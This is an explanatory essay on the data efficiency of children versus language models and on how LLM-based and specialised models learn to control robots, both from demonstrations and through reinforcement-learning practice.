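Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears 100,000 to a million words a month, or 12 to 120 million by age ten. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older estimate of 30,000 words a day, or about 110 million by age ten. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) reports training its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, or about 230,000 times the 110 million a child hears.

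But the child and the model did not reach the same level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes programs and answers specialist questions that no ten-year-old could. It is fairer to compare how much text learners need to reach the same level. BLiMP, a common grammar test, checks whether a model assigns the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a small open model with 410 million weights scored 80.5% on it after about 300 billion tokens. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best entry in a competition for models limited to 100 million words of text had scored 80.75% by May 2026. The competition model used less than a two-thousandth as much text, though it could go through the text up to ten times and its developers knew that BLiMP was part of the contest. Much of the gap in words between the child and the model therefore comes from how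 developers train models when text is plentiful.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has had 230,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old, but only about two-thirds as many bytes as a four-year-old. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has seen 10¹⁴ bytes, or roughly 2 megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. LeCun counts two bytes to a token, so the model's training text comes to about 0.66 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

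The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In an earlier version, from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the eyes supply 20 megabytes a second and the child's total of 10¹⁵ bytes is 50 times the text. In the version that The Next Web reported in 2026, the child's total is a tenth as large and the text is five times as large, so the two are equal. A byte of vision is also not worth the same as a byte of text. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in over 100 megabytes at LeCun's newer rate and learns almost nothing. People who are blind from birth receive no visual data, yet they learn to speak, reason and find their way around.

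Whether people or models learn more efficiently depends on the unit of measurement. GPT-6 Astra used actions about twice as efficiently as the typical successful person on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, but people use far less energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 1,750 kilowatt-hours over ten years. A single graphics processor drawing 700 watts uses that much in 104 days, and companies train large models on thousands of processors at once.

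The amount of experience needed for learning should be measured in the unit that is scarce for the job. For a robot on ice, this is usually attempts or hours of operation, because each attempt takes time and may damage something. Text is plentiful, so the huge amount a model needs matters only if the robot would need a similar amount of its own experience.

### Training on a child's ration of text

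The 100-million-word limit comes from the BabyLM Challenge, which researchers started in 2023 to find out how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Under the 2026 rules (BabyLM, 2026), entrants may use 100 million words or, in a smaller track, 10 million, and may go through the text at most ten times. They may also add captioned pictures or feedback from another model.

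Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten leading entries to the 10-million-word track as they stood on 8 September 2026. The highest overall score was 42.25, for the team's own model, whose training methods came from an AI system that ran the research itself. The best entry from anyone else had 41.80. These totals average nine measures on different scales, including how well a model predicts human reading times, so the scores on individual abilities are easier to interpret:

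| Ability | Range across the ten entries | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 67.1–73.1% | 50% |
| Saying where an object is after several moves | 16.6–29.4% | about 20% |
| Judging everyday physical actions | 36.1–40.7% | 37.5% |

(The figure of 20% assumes five possible answers to each question, as in the 2025 competition.)

The models learned a fair amount of grammar from ten million words but almost nothing about physical actions. More text helped only a little with knowledge of the world. In the 100-million-word track, the best score on a test of elementary world knowledge was 59.54% in September, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). Guessing would score about 50%. A child who has heard that many words knows that a full cup spills when it tips. The child most likely learned this by spilling things, which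 supports LeCun's view that the word count leaves out most of a child's education.

Adding pictures or interaction to language models' training has so far helped very little. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report, describes a track in which a small model could learn from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model wrote continuations of stories, the larger one scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning used those scores to adjust the small model. It averaged 37.6 over all the measures, compared with 37.3 for the organisers' own interactive model and 43.5 for their best model trained only on text. In the track for models trained on both pictures and text, the only entry scored below the organisers' comparison models on every measure. The organisers think the picture data they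 supplied may be partly to blame. Neither track let a model act on physical objects, so the results are little evidence of whether that would have worked better.

### Why people need less

Children also get better at learning. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

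(age)^κ

If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ run from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2^10.6, or about 1,550, so a word with odds of 1 to 1,550 at twelve months has even odds at two years. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

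Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly they learned individual words. The models' κ stayed close to 1. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve with age, and that children use the words they know to work out new ones. The study relies on a statistical fit and on which words parents heard their children say, so some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking.

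Ilya Sutskever thinks the difference is deeper. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever says today's models are like the first, only more so. Developers train them on every competition problem they can find, so doing well in competitions is weak evidence that the models will do well elsewhere.

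Evolution may account for part of the human advantage. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with much of what they need for both. Sutskever recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time indoors. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better learning method. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice, which he credits to a robust inner sense of how well the drive is going that lets the teenager correct mistakes without a teacher. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to copy.

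The ten hours leave out everything the teenager learned before. With 16 waking hours a day, a sixteen-year-old has spent over 90,000 hours seeing, moving and judging distances. If P is the experience a learner has before a task and m is the experience the task itself takes, then learning k tasks takes

P + k × m

in total. For the teenager, m is ten hours and P is 90,000 or more, with evolution on top. For an LLM, P is the pretraining text. Developers pay for it once, and every later task and every copy of the model draws on it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, make a similar separation between evolution, which sets an animal's starting point, and development, in which the animal learns from there. They describe learning by action as notoriously inefficient on its own, and argue that learning by observation can make it cheaper by supplying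 a compact description of the world and predictions of what will happen.

The main reply to Sutskever is that a pretrained model often learns a new task from a handful of examples in its context window. The evidence for small m has grown since the interview. Astra needed few actions to learn each game, and an open model with eight billion weights learned from 100 scenarios to follow a set of rules under attack. These results rule out the claim that models always need more attempts than people. They don't test Sutskever's point about the two students, because neither experiment measured whether the learning improved the model's performance on a different kind of task.

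A model also needs a lot of pretraining before it can learn from a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues dropped a plan to test BabyLM models with examples in a prompt, because 100 million words were too few for in-context learning to emerge reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism that in-context learning requires appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child hearing 30,000 words a day would take about 175 to 350 years to hear that much, yet children learn from a few examples before they start school. People are therefore much more efficient than LLMs over a whole lifetime of language. On a single new task, either can be more efficient, depending on how much of the task P already covers.

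Physical skills are at a disadvantage here. Text pretraining teaches a model little about how a slipping wheel feels, and developers have no recordings of touch and force on the scale of the trillions of tokens of text. They would have to build up P for those skills using machines, so the supply of robot experience matters.

### What a thousand robots could learn in a day

Machines can pool their experience. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of a model could work in different jobs across the economy and combine what they learned, whereas people cannot merge their minds. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 20 hours a day. Together they gather

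1,000 × 20 = 20,000 hours

every day, which is more than the 16,000 hours a child is awake in four years. In a year they gather 7.3 million hours, as much as about 450 four-year-olds.

Pooling experience across robots helps most with rare events. If a robot encounters a dangerous kind of ice on average once in 100,000 hours, a single robot working 20 hours a day would take almost 14 years on average to encounter it. A fleet of 1,000 would encounter it about every five days, and every robot could then learn from that encounter.

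But the total number of hours says nothing about how much the hours differ. Suppose the robots are learning how far they drift sideways on ice, and the drift varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, a variance of 400. Most of that variation is random from run to run, but a tenth of it comes from the pond, since some ponds are smoother than others. The variance then splits into 40 for the pond and 360 for the run. If all 1,000 robots make one run each on the same pond, the variance of their average is

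40 + 360/1,000 = 40.36

The random part has nearly vanished, but the pond's part has not shrunk at all, because every robot shared it. If ten robots each make one run on a different pond, the variance is

(40 + 360)/10 = 40

Ten robots on ten ponds learn slightly more about ice in general than a thousand robots on one pond. The thousand learn far more about their own pond, where their average is accurate to within about 0.6 centimetres. Repetition therefore helps a robot that will always work in the same place, but past a certain point it adds almost nothing for a robot that has to go somewhere new.

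Text behaves in a similar way. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a graduate student who has reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks and would gain little from another 180, because they mostly cover the same material. Repetition can still help. Lee also mentions research in which developers reused the same text up to four times with little loss of performance, and BabyLM models improved with extra passes through their small datasets, which is partly why the organisers limited the number of passes. Yang and colleagues point out that a second reading can consolidate a pattern, while a paraphrase or a new source teaches something different, and that the value of each depends on what the model already knows.

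A child's experience is not very varied either. The five-year-old in Sutskever's example spent most of the day in one house and still learned to see well enough to drive. Evolution may explain some of this, but children also choose what to look at and what to try next. Dupoux and colleagues contrast this with current AI, where engineers select the data and the training procedure. A child who has understood how one door works looks for something else to open, while a robot hired to move boxes will go through the same door 400 times a day. Its owner could send it to unfamiliar buildings to collect data, but it would move fewer boxes during those hours.

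## Language models that control robots

A robot that carries boxes through one door all day gathers little experience that helps it elsewhere. Many robotics developers therefore start with a network already trained on text and images from the web, then train it further on a much smaller amount of robot data. This works only if knowledge of words and pictures carries over to movement. A model may learn from a driver's handbook to slow down before a turn on ice, but the motors need exact numbers many times a second.

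### How a language model came to move an arm

Google showed in July 2023 that some of this knowledge carries over. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the work to PaLM-E, a Google model from March 2023 that took in pictures and text and wrote commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model on the robot turned each command into motion. Google then removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the motion itself. It called the result, RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a model built on an LLM that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

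RT-2 received a picture from the robot's camera and a question such as "What action should the robot take to move coke can to Taylor Swift?" It output a string of numbers, for example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The last seven numbers set where the gripper goes (128, 91, 241), how it rotates (5, 101, 127) and how far it opens (217). The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for a simple task.

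Like an LLM, RT-2 predicts the next token, but some of its tokens stand for positions. If those positions are numbered from 0 to 255 and cover 50 centimetres of travel, the model can aim the gripper to within about two millimetres.

Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots to teach RT-2 what movements the numbers produce. Over 17 months, people used remote control to guide the robots through more than 130,000 short tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting something in it. That is only about 20 tasks per robot per day.

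Researchers tested the Taylor Swift question by putting a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photos of three celebrities, and the robot moved the can to Swift's photo. Nothing in the robot data involved Swift, so the model must have recognised her from its web training. But it had already learned how to pick things up and move them from people operating robots by remote control.

### From tokens to trajectories

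Five roboticists left Google to help found Physical Intelligence, whose models show how the design has developed. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model from April 2026 with about five billion weights. Four billion belong to a vision-language model that began as Google's Gemma 3. The other 860 million or so form an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements.

At each step, π0.7 receives pictures from up to four cameras, including some from the past few seconds, along with the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. The vision-language part processes these inputs, and the action expert uses its internal activity to produce the next 50 movements at once, which cover one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the model computes the next set from newer pictures.

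The action expert outputs a continuous trajectory instead of choosing tokens. It uses a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them, in a few steps, into a plausible movement. Suppose a demonstrator set one of the pond robot's wheels to a speed of 0.6, and the random starting number is −0.4. In training, the network sees points on the line between the two and learns to output the difference,

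0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0

In use, π0.7 takes five steps, each adding a fifth of the network's output, so the number goes from −0.4 to −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The real model does this for every joint and all 50 movements at once.

Flow matching avoids a problem with simpler methods. If half the demonstrators drove left of a hole in the ice and half drove right, a network trained to minimise its average error would steer between them, into the hole. With flow matching, some starting numbers lead left and others lead right.

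Meanwhile, the vision-language part keeps training on both robot recordings and web material, such as questions about pictures. Robot training could still damage what it learned from the web, so the developers do not let the action expert's errors change the vision-language part's weights. Instead, the vision-language part learns about movement by predicting action tokens, much as RT-2 did.

The recordings include failures, clumsy demonstrations and attempts by earlier versions of the model. Each has labels for speed, quality from 1 to 5, and mistakes. When the robot is in use, the operator always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. The researchers trained versions of π0.7 to fold laundry, using steadily larger and lower-quality collections of recordings. The versions trained with labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse. So π0.7 learns partly from what robots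 did, contrary to the first premise, although the developers have to collect those attempts and train the model on them afterwards.

### What carries over to new tasks

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and of 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. People using the small robots usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table. With the larger arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits them better.

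The strongest evidence that web knowledge affected movement came from a test in which π0.7 had to take food from the microwave to the fridge. In the robot data, people had always moved food from the fridge to the microwave. The researchers added a second network, trained on images and videos from the web, that drew how the scene should look a few seconds later, and π0.7 moved towards that picture. These pictures were critical to success. But the robot already knew how to open doors and carry food, and the web knowledge gave it a different order in which to do these things.

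Google DeepMind's results for an earlier VLA show the same division. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* scores how far the robot gets with a task, and gives 0.83 for familiar conditions, 0.81 when things look different, 0.76 for new instructions, 0.70 for new tasks and only 0.54 for new actions. Text and images vary widely in appearance and wording but contain very little about how a new movement feels to make.

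Varied robot data helps with this. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data. The researchers admit they cannot be sure which tasks are new to the model, because the dataset is so large that a similar movement may appear in it under another label.

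People can also guide π0.7 through a longer task with verbal instructions. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that command, but it could follow a person's step-by-step instructions. The researchers then trained a planner on those instructions, without any new recordings of movement, and it prompted the robot about as well as the person had. One of the company's researchers said that success on an early air-fryer attempt rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour of rewording the instructions, according to BusinessGhana. An LLM's command of language evidently helps a robot that can already make the necessary movements.

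Physical Intelligence's customers still collect robot data for their own jobs. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes one customer after another recording demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot, and using its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Actor, has a wheel loader that fills a dump truck at a commercial site with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, needed four days of this cycle to get a robot to smooth the edges of small metal parts.

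Google DeepMind has moved on to controlling a robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf, and a five-fingered hand that ties knots. Parada gives no success rates and acknowledges that the robots still need to become faster and more precise.

### Training on movement instead of text

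The company Generalist instead trained its model GEN-1 from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data, according to *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). That is about as many hours as 31 children spend awake in their first four years. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would need 25 days to gather it. People can also record such data without a robot, by doing ordinary tasks with a pair of handheld grippers.

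GEN-1 became reliable at several repetitive jobs. longform.social reports that GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times and packed more than 1,800 blocks, with success rates of about 99%, compared with 64% for earlier models. It folded a box in about 12 seconds instead of 34. At that speed a robot would fold 300 boxes an hour, and a 1% failure rate would mean about three failures an hour that someone has to deal with. Hernández Dalas notes that some jobs need a success rate above 99%, and that GEN-1 cannot do every task.

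Its successor learns new tasks much faster. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that takes in the last 30 seconds of video and sensor readings and outputs 100 movements a second. To teach it a task, a person puts a recording of 3 to 12 seconds into that window, and the robot attempts the task with no change to the model's weights. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, it averaged 59% success. With about 50 demonstrations, or five minutes of data, and ten small updates to the weights, the average rose to 83%. The updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so the model probably already had most of the abilities the tasks required.

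GEN-1.5 also did things not shown in the demonstrations. After training on five minutes of someone sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The tasks are simple, the skills learned from a single recording fail more easily than trained ones, and all the figures come from Generalist.

GEN-1.5 did not start as a language model, so these results do not show that language models can learn movement from text. They do show that what a model learns depends heavily on the kind of record it learns from. People made most of the recordings, so GEN-1.5, like an LLM, learned largely from people's actions. Yet it acquired skills that LLMs have not so far learned from text.

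### A general LLM at the controls

The harder test of premise 1 is to connect a general-purpose LLM to a robot without any robot training. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports such a trial by Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. The two-armed robot was tested on two tasks, each with 20 fixed scenes. In the easier task, it had to put the only object into the only container. In the harder one, it had to pick the right one of three objects by name and put it into the right one of two containers.

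Toloka first had GPT-6 Astra write a conventional control program, which located the objects, built a three-dimensional model of the scene and planned a path for the arm. The program succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. It usually chose the right object but almost always failed to grasp unusual shapes such as clamps, because it had to provide for every case in advance. When Astra controlled the arm directly, using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes, and each attempt cost about $5. When Astra instead chose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in only 25% of the easier scenes.

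This is a company's own small test. The difference between 18 successes out of 20 and 6 is too large to be luck, but the test covered only one robot and one set of scenes. It also compared two uses of the same LLM, Astra, which did better when it could observe the result of each movement than when it had to write out all its knowledge beforehand.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in simulation. It used RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, and gave Astra 50 attempts at each. Each turn, Astra received three camera pictures and the arms' positions, and replied with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software then worked out the joint movements, with no network trained on robot data between Astra and the arms.

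Astra succeeded in 22.48% of its 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which scored 19.34%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, two versions before π0.7, scored 6.91%, which shows how much lower a robot model can score on somebody else's tasks than on its developer's. Two other LLMs, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, scored below 2%. The LLMs received a description of each task and its scoring, which the specialised models had not received.

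Astra's average hides a sharp split between tasks:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stack blocks as instructed in words | 40% | 2.7% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Pick out the matching tile in mahjong | 0% | 90% |

In the mahjong task, Astra could choose the correct tile but never completed the task. In the tower task, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Astra does best when the main difficulty is working out what to do, while the specialised models do best when it is the movement.

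Showing Astra how to do a task did not help. On 340 matched attempts, it succeeded 22.9% of the time without a demonstration, 17.9% with one given as pictures and positions, and 12.9% with one described in text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that suited the example but not the new scene. GEN-1.5 improved greatly after a single demonstration, but it had trained on movement for eight months. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they fit the idea that a model can use a demonstration only if it has already learned something about movement.

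Astra learned from its own movements. In eight scenes it could already solve, the researchers secretly interfered with the pictures or the controls. When they reversed the directions of the controls, it still succeeded in four of the eight, and in one of these it wrote a note that it had forward and back the wrong way round. When they shifted every movement by a random amount, averaging 10 centimetres, it succeeded in three.

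*Embo-Harness* (2026) tested whether Astra can control robots because its training included a lot of robot data. If so, it should be able to command the joints directly. On 20 simulated tasks, however, its success rate fell by 23 to 32 percentage points, to 20% or less, when it had to output joint positions or changes in them. *Embo-Harness* concludes that Astra's skill does not come mainly from learned habits of robot movement. Astra may still have practiced with gripper positions, but outsiders cannot check this because they cannot inspect the training data. If the conclusion is right, a good deal of physical competence comes from general knowledge of space and objects, and LLMs can do more physical work without robot training than the proponents of premise 1 expected.

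### On real arms

Simulated arms do not sag or overheat. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots but stopped because it repeatedly gave unsafe commands. Some of these damaged the equipment, but nobody was hurt.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, got further by adding software that limited how far an arm could move at once. They had nine LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control a pair of real arms on six tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 movements per attempt, and received partial credit for completing part of a task. The best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 48% and seldom finished a task. Astra, one of the nine models, graded the attempts from video, including its own.

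The researchers found that models rarely got stuck. They usually ran out of movements or made a mistake they could not undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach, so more movements would have raised the scores. Leet and colleagues cite an experiment by Jia and co-authors in which Astra could also write programs to move the arms. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task versions, but each attempt took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

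Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. That pace cannot last, since a score of 48% can double only once more. Costs also fell, but the fastest models are still expensive to run:

| Model | Parts of tasks completed per hour | Cost per part | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 54.4 | $4.51 | about $245 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 14 | $0.38 | about $5 |
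| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | $0.97 | about $7 |

Each hourly cost is the product of the other two columns and covers only the use of the model. A robot that uses a small specialised network to fold a box every 12 seconds is much faster than the systems in the table.

### Touch, new bodies, long tasks and reaction time

The arms in Leet and colleagues' experiment had no sense of touch except a reading of how far the gripper had closed. The walls of the bowls were so thin that this reading was the same whether the gripper held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models checked by lifting the gripper to see whether the bowl came too, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding. All five stronger models completed the task at least 70% of the time, and none of the four weaker ones did so more than 25% of the time. Trying something and looking at the result can make up for a missing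 sense when a mistake wastes only a few seconds. The pond robot could not use this method to detect that its wheels were losing grip before it began to slide.

A new body is less of a problem for an LLM that outputs only gripper positions, since other software controls the joints. But the model still has to account for what the arm cannot do. In one task, the robot had to stand up two bottles that lay almost at the limit of its reach, where few grips allow it to turn a bottle upright. It stood up at least one bottle in only 6 of 180 attempts. VLAs have to learn to control a new body from data, though they need less data than they used to. Parada says that one Gemini model adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours' work and typically fewer than 200 examples.

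Small failure rates compound over long tasks. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot recover from a failure completes a ten-step task only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. On RoboDojo's long tasks, Astra succeeded 8.25% of the time and the best specialised model 32.25%. The robot also has to remember what it has already done. Physical Intelligence added a memory system in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes, and Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 tracks progress through hundreds of decisions over several minutes.

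Reaction time is the hardest of these limits for a general LLM. If it needs six seconds to choose each movement, a robot moving at one metre per second travels six metres before the next command, which is then based on an outdated picture. In the RoboDojo tests, Astra missed objects on a moving conveyor belt, and Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to respond that an arm overheated while holding itself up in an awkward position. π0.7 was trained with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, in which the same robot would travel 24 centimetres. Even small models can be too slow if they run in a distant data centre, and Physical Intelligence reports that some of its customers had trouble with their network connections.

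Developers therefore often divide the work between two models. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a model that talks to people and plans, and leaves the movement to a faster VLA. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which Astra reviews and corrects the movements that π0.5 proposes. The general model can then plan slowly while the smaller one reacts quickly. The arrangement is still limited by how well the smaller model moves the robot, and according to *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), the amount and variety of robot data limit how far such models generalise.

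The slow model can also help train the fast one. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a general LLM controls a robot directly but slowly, and the researchers use its recorded attempts to train a fast model that runs locally. An LLM that has never trained on robot data can therefore produce some, at least for tasks that the robot can do slowly. Crossing the pond is not one of them, because the robot has to react quickly when a wheel starts to slip.

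## Robots that improve by practice

Robots can learn fast reactions through practice, meaning reinforcement learning from their own attempts. They have learned physical skills this way for years, but many used small networks with no language model, so their success is not evidence that an LLM can do the same. The premise about data also depends on how many hours the practice takes and how much damage it causes.

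### The loop on a real robot

In 2025 Physical Intelligence put one of its vision-language-action models through several rounds of practice. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle. Developers first train the model on human demonstrations of a task, such as making espresso. The robot then attempts the task several hundred times. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over by remote control to prevent or repair a serious mistake. Afterwards people judge whether each attempt succeeded.

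Training the model to copy these attempts would only teach it to repeat its mistakes, as Physical Intelligence points out. The developers need to know which movements within an attempt helped. For this they train a second network as a value function V, which here estimates the number of steps still needed to finish the task, written as a negative number. Failed attempts get a very low value. For a stretch of N steps, the counterpart of the temporal difference error is the advantage:

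advantage = V(after) − V(before) − N

Suppose the second network expects the robot to need 100 more steps, so V is −100. Fifty steps later it expects 30 more, so V is −30. The advantage is −30 + 100 − 50 = 20, meaning the robot got 20 steps further than expected. If the robot had fumbled the coffee filter and the network's estimate were still 90 steps, the advantage would be −90 + 100 − 50 = −40.

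The developers then label each movement in the recordings "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and train the model on all of them. An operator's corrections always count as positive. In use, the model always receives the positive label, much as operators always ask π0.7 for quality 5. Each round starts again from the original pretrained model and uses all the data gathered so far, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift over repeated rounds.

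The corrections serve the same purpose as in DAgger, but they mainly fix large mistakes. Operators disrupt the robot's movement when they take over, they are not consistent, and their corrections do little for its overall speed. Improvement in speed and finer detail has to come from the robot's own scored attempts.

### Why practice is slow

After a robot plugs in a cable, something has to unplug it before the next attempt. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that two hours of training on an Ethernet cable produced 15 minutes of robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest of the time.

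Practice also wears out the machine. The company Humanoid, which builds robots for factories and warehouses, trains them around the clock on real tasks, often with heavy objects. Reinforcement learning requires trying new movements, some of which cause damage. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* describes two safeguards. The arms give way when they hit something unexpectedly, and a sensor at the wrist halts the robot if the force passes a limit. Software then plays the latest commands backwards to pull the arm away. A halt ends the attempt, so the robot loses the reward it might have earned. Halts became rarer over a training run.

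A person or a program also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Amin and colleagues relied on people for this. Other developers train a separate network on examples to recognise a finished task, which works if the result is visible. Humanoid could automate the scoring for picking metal rings out of a bin, so it limited practice to that part of a longer job. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method that starts from 20 demonstrations and adds human corrections, measures human effort as the share of steps in each attempt during which a person is in control.

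Real workplaces also change while the robot practises. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average score rose from about 0.6 to about 0.75, but the score of the old policy, which the company was still running in about a tenth of the attempts, rose by just as much. The task had become easier, and the robot had learned nothing from practice. Small improvements in other experiments are hard to trust without such a comparison.

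### From one hour to five days

In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), a four-legged robot started on its back and learned to walk from scratch, without a simulator or demonstrations. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. The researchers then kept knocking it over with a large pole, and within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

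The robot learned so quickly because it practised mostly in a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. One network learned this model from the recorded movements, and another tried out thousands of action sequences in it while the real robot kept moving. With a standard method that had no world model, the robot learned in an hour to roll over but not to stand. Wu and colleagues also used the world-model method on a robot arm, which took eight hours to learn to move balls between bins at 2.5 a minute, approaching the speed of a person steering the arm with a joystick. The arm barely improved for the first two hours because it received a reward only when it happened to grasp something.

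Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) got further by adding human help in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, began with 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, and an operator could take control at any time. In one to two and a half hours, robots learned to fit parts to a computer motherboard, assemble a car dashboard and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower, with success rates near 100% on almost every task. Networks trained only to imitate the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often and worked more slowly. The operators' corrections were crucial on the harder tasks.

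Neither project used a language model. Luo and colleagues used a small network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, and trained the rest of the system for one task at a time.

An LLM-based model can make such short practice more useful without doing the learning itself. In *RL Token*, by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, a vision-language-action model proposes a short sequence of movements. A much smaller network receives the proposal and a compressed summary of the large model's internal activity, then edits the movements. Only the small network learns during practice, and it is small enough to update hundreds of times a second. To keep it from merely copying the proposals, the researchers leave them out of a random share of the training examples.

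This is the method that needed 15 minutes of data for the Ethernet cable. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration, and its median attempt took less than half as long as the median demonstration. In the terms used earlier, the large model supplied the prior learning P, so m, the practice for the new task, was very small. The method refines only the hardest few seconds of a task that the large model can already nearly do.

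In the longest experiments, Amin and colleagues used practice to adjust their whole LLM-based model, including the vision-language part. Practice roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso, and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The final success rate was about 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The cardboard box task had two rounds of practice, each with 960 attempts of up to ten minutes, or at most 160 hours per round. The robot's output fell after the first round and doubled after the second, so practice would have seemed harmful if it had stopped after the first.

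Humanoid also trained its vision-language-action models directly:

| Task | Practice | Success before | Success after | What learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a tiny screw (Xu and colleagues) | at most a few hours | 20% | 65% | small network working with a fixed LLM-based model |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up (Amin and colleagues) | 1,200 attempts, at most about 67 hours | often failed | 97% | whole LLM-based model |
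| Handing a bottle to a person (Humanoid) | about 3 days | 80% | 98% | LLM-based model |
| Lifting a tote with both arms (Humanoid) | about 4 days | 77.6% | 98.9% | LLM-based model |
| Grasping metal rings (Humanoid) | about 5 days | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps | LLM-based model |
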